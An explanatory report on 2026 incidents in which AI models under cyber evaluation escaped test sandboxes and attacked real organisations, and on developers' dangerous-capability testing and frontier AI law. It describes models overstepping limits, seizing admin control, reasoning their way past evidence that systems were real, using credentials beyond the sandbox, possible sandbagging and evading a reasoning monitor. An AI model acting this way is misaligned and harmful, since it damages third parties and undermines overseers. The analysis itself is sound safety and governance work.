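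AISI began its tests four days after the public notice, but the notice did not prevent the accident. OpenAI had described models escaping from a sealed environment, whereas AISI's models had internet access from the start. A tester could easily have read the notice as a warning about flaws in sealed environments and missed the wider lesson that a model might attack real organisations to complete a test. UK AISI says it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced.

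### Failures to detect and failures to pass on

Nobody knew about the January run for seven months, so a duty to warn other developers would not have helped, but a duty to review records might have helped a great deal. Irregular had built the January test too, and it had the same kind of fault. If Anthropic had found the run in February, Irregular could probably have closed the connection before Anthropic's accidents in April and Google's in May.

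Such a duty would have to specify which records to search. Anthropic's first review relied on an AI agent to find the relevant runs, and it missed a set that also had internet access. Anthropic had already published the review when it came across these runs in August, while assembling transcripts for an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, Claude reviewed those, and the company found no further incident of similar severity.

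At OpenAI, people saw warning signs weeks before the break-in, but the information did not reach everyone who needed it. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team saw a model in May using an improvised message board and gaining internet access it was not supposed to have. On 27 June, staff traced a monitoring alert to a cyber evaluation, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, staff discovered that models had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. Staff took the service offline, made repairs and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. The next day, models reached the internet again.

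The leaders responsible for incident response did not know at the time how significant the models' messages to one another were. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. A legal duty to warn competitors would probably have achieved little in June, because the people who would have had to send the warning did not understand what had happened. OpenAI first needed a rule about which alerts stop an evaluation and who is told about them.

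By Friday 24 July, Anthropic had established that its models had attacked real systems when a test gave them internet access. AISI began testing Mythos 5 with internet access the next day. Anthropic reports notifying Irregular and the affected organisations on Monday 27 July, but does not mention alerting AISI. An immediate warning to everyone testing its models without filters might have prevented AISI's accident or cut it short. AISI stopped its tests on 28 July, but did not tell OpenAI about them until 3 August.

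Some incidents became public only because outsiders investigated. In September, researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a disused German wiki and traced the activity to OpenAI's models. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged it had not publicly disclosed the episode. Willison (2026), a programmer who logs such accidents, notes that three of the same researchers also reported that OpenAI's models had attacked RubyGems, a software distribution service, in May.

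Google knew about its three incidents in July but said nothing publicly until The Wall Street Journal asked about them. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports the company's explanation that its safety checks had worked as intended. The silence probably did little harm to other users of Irregular, who already knew of the fault. But it delayed evidence that would have interested any developer, namely that another company's model had stopped in the same situation.

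### How far the minefield comparison holds

The accidents had different immediate causes. OpenAI's models exploited an unknown flaw, Anthropic's used a connection left open by mistake, and AISI provided the connection on purpose. In July, Anthropic stressed the contrast with OpenAI, adding that it had found its incidents through its own review and that its newest model had stopped by itself.

These differences affect what a warning can achieve. OpenAI reported the software flaws to JFrog, the company that makes the program, and Willison found eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI staff in the notes for the repaired version. The repair removes those flaws for everyone who installs it, but it would not have closed the connection at Irregular or changed AISI's decision to allow internet access. Each tester had to make those corrections separately.

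The Irregular cases are also closer to one piece of evidence than to four, because the four developers that had accidents shared a faulty testing service. The independent evidence comes from OpenAI, Irregular and AISI, which ran separate test environments.

OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI had all given models tasks that were difficult or impossible to complete as intended. In May, OpenAI's models were already trying to get around their restrictions when a training task depended on files they could not reach. In two of the incidents Anthropic published in July, the model had trouble reaching its simulated target and looked elsewhere. Some of AISI's instructions wrongly implied that the exercise had no solution within the rules. AISI cautions that this is only part of the explanation, because some models also broke the rules when they had everything they needed. Still, any developer that tests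 a persistent model on a broken task with the model's filters off risks the same behaviour. That shared risk supports the minefield comparison better than the number of companies involved.

Anthropic later gave more weight to the models' own behaviour. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to think that everything was simulated. By September it had concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless. When researchers edited the record of Mythos 5's run to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

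The newest model's decision to stop was also less reassuring than it had looked, because the model continued the attack in most reruns from points in the same transcript. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic is unsure how well these simulations predict conduct on real systems. The change in Anthropic's diagnosis suggests that a hazard notice issued quickly may identify a real danger but misstate its cause, so other developers also need the correction.

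These events don't directly show what happens when a developer reaches a dangerous capability long after the leaders. The four American companies were all working near the frontier, and the one with the earliest known accident was not the first to publish. Kimi K3 is the closest example here of a later developer's model. The Standard reported Frontier Security's warning that other strong reasoning models with similar access could probably find the same way out. Kimi K3's weights are also public, so people with no connection to Moonshot can repeat the test with no better isolation.

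### What the organisations changed

Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. The intruder had moved through its systems over a weekend, and Hugging Face says a serious alert now reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week.

OpenAI blocked the evaluation and, on 25 July, stopped all training and use of the research model that had driven most of the attack. Its plan includes tighter network controls, regular automated attempts to break its own defences, and a central process for responding to incidents. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the company also paused parts of its work on its next model, Astra. Willison quotes OpenAI's chief strategy officer as saying in October that staff could now stop training immediately if a model reached the internet without permission.

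Anthropic paused its cyber evaluations and built a system that blocks a model's attempt to leave a test before the action takes effect. It also asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of rules. Anthropic wants testers to:

- block internet access by default and check the isolation before every evaluation;
- have the model try to escape under close supervision, before the real runs begin;
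- confirm that the task has a solution;
- state which targets and actions the exercise allows;
- monitor each run as it happens and stop it if the model leaves the agreed scope.

Anthropic now recommends telling a model that it *should not* use the internet, rather than that it *has no* internet access. The old wording was false in these tests and gave the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the simulation. In later trials, Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but a monitor that reviewed the models' written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated.

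UK AISI adopted several of the same precautions. It now requires a specific justification for internet access, and it is introducing live monitoring and checks that tasks can be solved by the intended route. It is also auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed, as Anthropic had done successfully.

The other companies have published less detail. Google says it worked with Irregular on changes to the testing process. Rigsby's *Meta AI Model Hacks External System During Security Test* reports that Meta promised a full retrospective. Irregular said it had fixed the known problems and would publish a paper on safe testing. The Record quotes a critic, Woodward, who objected that Irregular's account gave no dates or criteria outsiders could use to verify the improvements.

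In September, OpenAI said it would publish a framework for reporting such incidents. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that voluntary disclosure had limits and that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not have covered these events.

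## How a developer finds a dangerous capability before release

Developers ran the tests that went wrong in 2026 because they can learn what a model can do only by trying it out. To test for a capability that could cause severe harm, they give the model tasks that stand in for the harm.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) was an early and detailed account of how such tests should inform a company's decisions. Its contributors came from AI companies, including Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and from universities and research groups. The paper separates dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, from alignment evaluations, which measure whether it is inclined to do harm. Because a user could misuse even a model with no such inclination, the paper proposes treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough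 to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it acts against its makers' wishes. Extreme harm here means, for example, tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

### From a feared harm to a decision

A developer begins with a threat model, an account of who might do what harm and which step the AI model would make easier. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* explains that people who want to carry out a biological attack rarely have the expertise, which a model might supply. In Anthropic's 2025 threat model, the attacker has a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, and needs help through a long series of steps that often fail. Anthropic worried more about a model that could help throughout a long project than about one that gave away a single fact, such as the formula of a nerve agent.

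The developer then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it must take stated precautions. Anthropic's threshold was the ability to significantly help such people obtain, make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. "Significantly" doesn't specify an amount, so each test also needs a numerical cutoff and a baseline. Anthropic's baseline was what people could achieve with the tools available in 2023. If it had compared each model only with the previous one, many small improvements could have carried a model past the threshold without any of them looking alarming.

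Testers cannot stage a real attack, so they choose tasks that resemble parts of one. A novice might write a plan for a weapon or grow a harmless virus, and a model might answer questions about failed experiments or attack a simulated network. Every task leaves something out. For instance, a good written plan does not prove that its author could carry it out in a laboratory.

Elicitation means getting the model to perform as well as it can. Testers connect it to search engines and specialist software, let it reason at length, study its failures and rewrite their instructions. They also try to test a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training to refuse harmful requests, because refusals can hide what the model is able to do, as can the filters they switch off in hacking tests.

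A high score means little unless the testers know how well people do without the model. In an uplift trial, they compare a group that has the model with a group that has only the internet. One common measure of uplift is the ratio of the two average scores, U = S_with / S_without, so an uplift of 1 means the model made no difference.

Developers also need a safety margin, because testing takes time and the next model may be much stronger. In 2025, Anthropic treated a score below 50 per cent on one virology test as evidence that a model was under its threshold, and a score above 80 per cent as evidence that it was over. A score in between meant more testing was needed.

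After finding a dangerous capability, a developer can add safeguards. Shevlane and colleagues also list finding out why the capability emerged, changing the training method, training a weaker model instead, restricting the release, and abandoning the release. They warn against changing the training in a way that improves the test score without removing the underlying problem.

### When to test

Shevlane and colleagues wanted evaluation to start before the main training run. The developer would test earlier models and small experimental ones, then forecast how the planned model would perform. Such forecasts fail when an ability appears only at a larger scale, so the developer would test again at regular intervals during training and be ready to pause. It would run more tests before release, perhaps for a minimum period set by law. After release, the developer would monitor how people use the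 model and repeat the tests whenever it retrains the model or gives it new tools.

They also suggested testing models before staff use them inside the company, particularly as coding assistants, since a model might be able to insert subtle flaws into the company's own software. Companies have since adopted this to some extent. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers a review before internal deployment.

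Several hazards can arise before public release, so testing a model only just before then is too late. A thief can steal a model as soon as it exists. The test-environment breaches of 2026 happened during training and evaluation, in some cases with models the public could not use. A company's staff may also use a model to speed up AI research for months before customers see it.

The version that reaches customers may not be the most capable one. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, METR tested an early version that was better at AI research than the released model, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. A rule that applied only to the released model would not have covered that early version.

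Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that determining whether a model has crossed a capability threshold takes longer as models get closer to it. Testers can stop when a clearly weak model fails the easy tests, but a borderline model requires slow, expensive trials with human participants.

### Claude Opus 4 and the stronger safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic faced such a borderline case with Claude Opus 4. In its main trial, groups of 8 to 10 people hired from outside the company had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans on how well they covered the key steps.

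The control group scored 25 per cent on average and the group with Opus 4 scored 63 per cent, a 2.53-fold uplift. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 gave an uplift of 1.70, and Anthropic put the figure for its previous model, Sonnet 3.7, at 1.53. Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was below the lower threshold, and every participant's plan contained a critical failure, but Anthropic considered 2.53 too close to that threshold to rule the danger out.

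The caution was reasonable given the size of the trial. Anthropic reported a margin of 13 percentage points on both scores. At the extremes of those margins, the ratio could be as low as about 1.3, a slight benefit, or as high as about 6.3, an alarming one. The estimate had also risen by 1.0 from one generation to the next, and another rise of that size would have taken it well past 2.8.

The trial was also limited because no result could have reached the uplift that Anthropic associated with significant additional risk. The control group averaged 25 per cent, so even if everyone who used the model had produced a perfect plan, the uplift would have been only fourfold. The trial could still help clear a model on that measure.

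The company's other evidence was mixed. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one of two long virology tasks, above the line that suggested danger, and 0.72 on the other, below it. Specialists from Deloitte found substantially increased risk in parts of the process, but also errors that would have stopped many attackers. On a set of 33 questions about biological weapons, the model beat experts on 17, short of Anthropic's threshold of 27 and one fewer than Sonnet 3.7.

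Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 under its AI Safety Level 3 because it could no longer show that the model didn't need this level, though it had not concluded that it did. The new measures included classifiers, which are separate models that check requests and answers in real time and block help with biological weapons. Anthropic also offered rewards to people who found ways around these blocks, and made the model's weights harder to steal. Within weeks, Ho and Berg (2025) asked in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* how well AI labs' biorisk tests reflected an amateur's chances of making a weapon.

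Few other companies had comparable evidence. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials*, a July 2025 comparison of seven developers, lists only Anthropic as having run a trial of this kind. It evidently omits an older OpenAI trial of GPT-4 with 50 biology experts and 50 students. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* reports that access to GPT-4 raised accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 for the experts and 0.25 for the students, but neither increase was statistically significant.

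### The same generation of models in a real laboratory

Being able to write a plan for growing a virus is very different from being able to grow one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of its kind to test practical laboratory work. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use both the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including the Opus 4 series. The companies' safety classifiers were off.

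The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they were trying to produce was harmless. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to choose. The main measure was how many completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The people judging the samples did not know which group each one came from.

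Only 4 of the 77 people with access to models completed all three tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6 per cent), a difference easily explained by chance. Models may have helped people grow cells. On that task, 68.8 per cent of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The model group also got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

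Computer-based tests had suggested that models help novices much more. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent across a range of biology tests. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about laboratory problems, novices with models scored 28 per cent and those without scored 5 per cent. Expert virologists average about 22 per cent.

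The gap has two main explanations, with different implications for future models. The first is that laboratory work requires manual skills that people learn by watching and practising, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource. If a lack of these skills was the main obstacle, better text answers will help only a little. The second is that the models frequently gave wrong answers, according to an analysis of the participants' conversations by the non-profit SecureBio and the think tank RAND, described in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. A later model could correct those mistakes, and the same trial might then have a different result.

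The trial shows that a novice may be able to do far less than an impressive plan suggests, but it does not prove that Anthropic's precautions were unnecessary. Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst case, since their participants were ordinary novices and 40 per cent of those with models never uploaded an image to the model.

### The position in 2026

Anthropic now assumes that its strongest models pass the May 2025 threshold, which it now calls CB-1, and no longer puts much effort into checking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, a report published with the model in September, gives scores of 0.81 and 0.87 on the two long virology tasks, both above the line for concern. The company uses classifiers, restricted access and protection against theft for these models and judges the remaining risk to be low but not negligible.

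The open question is now whether models reach a higher threshold, CB-2. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists needed to develop a *new* chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic asked experts to develop attack scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rate its contribution from 0 to 4, where 4 means insight that few people in the world could offer. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0.

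The company also ran a defensive exercise. Five biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease with help from Mythos 5.1. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of other biologists, and seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Anthropic accepted that the other biologists had done nearly as well as the specialists, but concluded that the model was below CB-2 because it produced few original ideas, made errors that only experts would catch and expressed too much confidence in its plans.

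Mythos 5.2 improved on these results. In a similar exercise, graders estimated that the reports made with it would take people 15 working days to produce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for reports made with Anthropic's Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic again judged the model below CB-2. Mowshowitz agreed, but objected that nobody outside the company knows what result would have changed the decision.

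Stronger safeguards also block harmless work, a problem Anthropic has been trying to reduce. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the number of biology requests blocked by Fable 5, its public model, by about 85 per cent. The model still refuses requests in virology and toxicology. A developer that uses safeguards as a precaution therefore has to keep deciding how broadly to apply them.

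### Ruling a capability out and failing to find it

A developer that reports finding no dangerous capability may mean only that its tests didn't detect one, or also that the tests could have detected one if the model had it. The developer can support the second claim only if its tests are sensitive enough.

Suppose a model succeeds at an attack in 5 per cent of attempts. Testers who stop after 30 attempts have about a 21 per cent chance (0.95^30) of never seeing the attack work. Someone who could make 100 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once.

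How much repeated attempts help an attacker depends on whether the attacker can recognise a success. A hacker knows at once when a break-in has worked, but someone following biological advice may not know which answer is right. Anthropic used this argument in 2025 to justify relying on Opus 4's average score of 0.45 on a set of unusual biology questions, instead of the 0.81 it averaged when only the best of 30 attempts counted.

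Small trials can also miss a real effect. Hong and colleagues expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the model group to complete the central tasks. So few people in either group did that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. Its failure to find a significant effect is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that the models didn't help. The range around the uplift estimate of 1.4 is more informative because it makes an average uplift above 2.6 unlikely, at least for those models and users.

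A dispute over Mythos 5.2 concerns the same distinction. One of Anthropic's thresholds is met when AI has doubled the company's rate of progress in AI research, and the company judged that Mythos 5.2 did not reach it. Mowshowitz quotes an estimate of 1.88, with a 95 per cent range from 1.62 to 2.28, which, as he argues, does not rule out a doubling. The day after the release, Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from *future* models.

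Since February 2026, Anthropic has put less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to hugobowne's *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Mythos Preview. The change lets the company consider evidence that doesn't fit a single number. It also makes the decision harder for outsiders to check, because they cannot say in advance which findings would count against release.

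### How tests miss a capability

Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. One of Anthropic's tests for CB-2 compares a model with 57 skilled people at designing RNA sequences. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, points out that the people could spend two to three hours on the task, while the model had a budget of one million tokens, or pieces of text, costing about $50. It estimates that the people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. The analysis agrees that Mythos 5.1 is probably below CB-2, but recommends testing whether its score rises with a larger budget.

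Removing a model's safeguards can also make it perform worse. On one of the virology tasks in 2025, the finished Claude 4 models outscored the helpful-only versions that Anthropic used for testing. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks. As a simple precaution, a developer can test both versions and take the higher score.

Models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and its public version, Fable 5.2, flagged suspected tests more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict.

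Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios with a deliberately weakened sandbox, the barrier that separates a test from other systems. Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. The later models may be much more careful, or they may be better at recognising a test. The scores alone don't show which explanation is right, so Anthropic also examines training records, the models' work inside the company and their internal workings.

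Test awareness is a more direct problem for alignment evaluations than for capability evaluations. A model that recognises an alignment test can pass by behaving well, but to hide a capability it has to perform badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's monitoring found no sandbagging by Mythos 5.1. That result is weaker evidence because the company also ranked the model among the most capable it had tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at carrying out side tasks unnoticed.

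Evaluators cannot tell from a low score alone whether a model is still partly refusing or is holding back. Anthropic believes the underperformance it saw in biology did not significantly affect its conclusions. Shevlane and colleagues recommended studying how a model produces its answers as well as the answers themselves, and testing throughout development. A skill that appears in an early version but not a later one would at least call for an explanation.

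Tests also become too easy. In 2025, Anthropic used a programming test to rule out a certain level of independence in its models. It could no longer do so if a model succeeded in 20 per cent of attempts. Opus 4 succeeded in 33 per cent and Sonnet 4 in 28 per cent, so the company stopped using the test for that purpose. All its models had also beaten the expert average on the Virology Capabilities Test, including Sonnet 3.7, which it had released without the stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing. A perfect score shows that a model has at least the ability the test measures, but not how much more it can do.

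When automated tests stop being useful, companies rely more on expert opinion. The LessWrong analysis estimates that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the CB-2 assessment of Mythos 5.1, and finds no new automated test for CB-2 since May 2026. With only three chemists, a single rating of 0 is a third of the evidence.

Other abilities appear only when somebody gives the model better tools. In 2025, Anthropic ran one set of biology questions without search or specialist biology software, both of which a determined user could add. Hong and colleagues note that newer systems built for biologists make far fewer errors with genetic sequences, the kind of task on which models had often misled participants in their study. A developer that controls access to its model can repeat its tests when such tools appear and tighten its safeguards. OpenAI published a new round of biology, cyber and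 self-improvement tests with GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for life scientists, in its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026).

### Similar abilities, different thresholds

Each company writes its own thresholds, so ratings from different companies are not directly comparable. In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better*. Two months later, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the second tier of its cyber scale, although Mythos, like Astra, had come close to a perfect score on ExploitBench.

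| Company and threshold | What a model must be able to do | Company's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a chemical or biological weapon | Mythos 5.1 treated as having reached it |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Replace scarce world-leading experts in developing a new weapon | Mythos 5.2 below it |
| Anthropic, cyber Tier 2 | Carry out whole cyber operations alone, inventing new methods and adapting to keep its access | Mythos 5.2 below it |
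| OpenAI, cyber Critical | Find unknown flaws and exploit them across well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance | GPT-6 Astra reached it |

The definitions explain part of the difference. A model that could break into well-protected systems but not keep its access once defenders respond would be "Critical" for OpenAI but below Tier 2 for Anthropic. The models may also differ in ways that a nearly saturated test no longer reveals. An outsider who knew only the two labels could easily conclude that Astra was far more dangerous than Mythos 5.2, but the published scores don't establish that.

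Thresholds also change. Anthropic's August risk report lists revisions to the thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A company may have good reasons to revise a threshold as it learns more, but doing so makes it harder to compare this year's model with last year's.

Common thresholds would make a warning far more useful. If a company announced that its model had reached an agreed level, every later developer would know what to look for and how to tell whether its own model had reached it. Companies would also be less tempted to choose a definition that their next product happens to satisfy. They already share some tests, but they have not agreed on which score should lead to which precaution. Anthropic received the Virology Capabilities Test through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and both Anthropic and OpenAI use a test in which the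 model predicts how a harmless virus's shell will assemble.

Companies that agree on a shared test may choose a poor one and keep it. If the industry had agreed in early 2025 to require stronger safeguards for any model that beat the average expert on the Virology Capabilities Test, the rule would have covered Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, which fell below Anthropic's threshold on its wider set of tests. The laboratory trial that summer suggests the rule would have overstated how much such models could help a novice. Companies might also train their models to do well or badly on the agreed test, and they would all miss any dangers it didn't measure.

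## What the law requires developers to test and report

No law in force replaces the companies' differing thresholds with one set of tests and limits. By December 2026, the European Union and California had binding rules on how frontier developers handle dangerous capabilities, and New York's were due to take effect on 1 January 2027. All three require developers to look for dangers in their own models but mostly let them decide which results are alarming.

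The European duties come from the AI Act of 2024, which has special rules for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the frontier models. The Safety and Security chapter of a July 2025 Code of Practice explains how companies can meet them. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show that it complies in another way. The American rules are in California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, and in New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which New York State Senate's *S. 8828* rewrote in 2026. All three laws measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations the computers perform.

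| | EU AI Act and Code | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Suppliers to the EU market of general-purpose models trained with over 10^25 operations, or of models the Commission designates | Developers using over 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
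| What they must test | Systemic risks, using state-of-the-art evaluations and adversarial testing | Catastrophic risks, as the company's own framework provides | As in California |
| When | During development, before release and afterwards | Before release or extensive internal use, as the framework provides | As in California |
| Who receives the results | The EU's AI Office; the public gets a summary where necessary | The public gets a summary at release; a state office gets summaries on internal use | As in California, with a different state office |
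| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Who can stop a release | The European Commission | Nobody, under this law | Nobody, on the strength of a test result |
| Maximum penalty | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

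The Commission has been able to enforce the European duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. But a company does not need the Commission's approval to release a model, so the Commission will often use these powers only after customers have the model, which is too late if it is open-weight.

New York forbids large developers from operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, but includes nothing about what the model can do.

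The American government has stopped a release without any law of this kind. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes how export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that month. The Department of Commerce rescinded the controls before July but reserved the right to revisit the matter. Members of Congress from both parties asked what the legal basis had been. When officials can act only through export law, they have no agreed test to cite, and the company can't know beforehand what would satisfy the government.

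### Following one's own framework, or running set tests

California requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten topics, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the security of unreleased models. The law does not set the thresholds or specify how to measure a model against them. A company could apparently meet the requirement on outside assessors by stating that it seldom uses any.

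If the law required developers to run specified tests, it or a regulator acting under it would name the test, the budget the model gets and the score at which precautions begin, so the same result would have the same consequences for every developer. SB 53 instead requires OpenAI to follow its own definition of a "Critical" cyber capability and Anthropic to follow its own definition of Tier 2, and the two definitions differ. Either company can change its definition if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

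A company can be fined for breaking its framework but not for having a weak one, which gives it a reason to promise little. Both states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which limits how far a company can exaggerate the strength of a weak framework. New York also requires the framework to describe the company's practices "in detail", although Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* treats the two states' required frameworks as identical.

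*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting California's SB 53 into practice, describes an evidence dilemma, in which governments that act early may entrench bad policies and those that wait may leave the public exposed. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions because they have most of the expertise, and requires them to disclose evidence that later laws can use. This approach has spread, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus on published safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation.

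These laws are weakest on verification. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but the final law does not. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's overview of the state laws. But these audits only check compliance, so an auditor can confirm that a company ran every test in its framework without showing that the tests were sensitive enough to detect the danger.

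Europe's rules are stricter about how developers test for dangerous capabilities. Article 55 of the AI Act requires evaluations that follow standardised protocols and reflect the state of the art. The Code lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Testers must put enough effort into elicitation to match what a likely misuser could achieve, which addresses one of the most common ways tests miss a capability. Signatories must also use independent evaluators, with limited exceptions, such as for models similar to ones that have already passed an assessment.

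But the Code leaves each company to define its own risk tiers and decide how much risk is acceptable. A European regulator can therefore object to poor testing more easily than to the risk limits a company has chosen.

### Principles and rules

Lawyers have long argued over how specific regulation should be. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) applies this debate to frontier AI. A principle might require frontier systems to be safe and secure, while a rule might require developers to evaluate models by following a named protocol. Rules are easier for regulators to enforce and make it easier for developers to know whether they are complying, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator who isn't sure which behaviour would help, but they create uncertainty and cost more to enforce.

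Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, closely supervising how companies apply them, building up the regulator's expertise quickly, and moving toward rules over time. They say this advice assumes, among other things, that people understand the risks poorly, that safety practices are immature, that developers are best placed to improve those practices but lack the right incentives, and that regulators know too little to write detailed requirements. Anyone who rejects these assumptions, they say, might reasonably prefer more rules.

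Some of these assumptions remain more accurate than others. Regulators know more than they did in 2024 because British and American government testers now run their own cyber ranges. But they still know too little about biology to set a pass mark, because written tests and the large laboratory trial gave conflicting results on how much models help novices.

Test isolation is a better candidate for rules. Anthropic and UK AISI adopted similar, quite specific precautions after the breaches of 2026, and a regulator could write these into rules today with little risk of a serious mistake. Schuett and colleagues allow for this mixture because the right level of detail can vary by requirement.

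They also assume that frontier developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty, which is true of the leading companies but may be wrong about those that follow. A company with a large policy team can work out what "state of the art" evaluation involves, but a small laboratory that reaches the same capability a year later would probably find a list of tests more useful.

Vague duties also draw political objections. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed in March 2026 addressed the objection by bringing the law into line with California's. The amended law makes companies' paperwork requirements clearer but still doesn't specify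 a test.

### Regulating models or companies

Under each of the three laws, whether a model is covered depends on how much computation was used to train it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that training computation is the wrong trigger and that the law should cover large AI developers as organisations.

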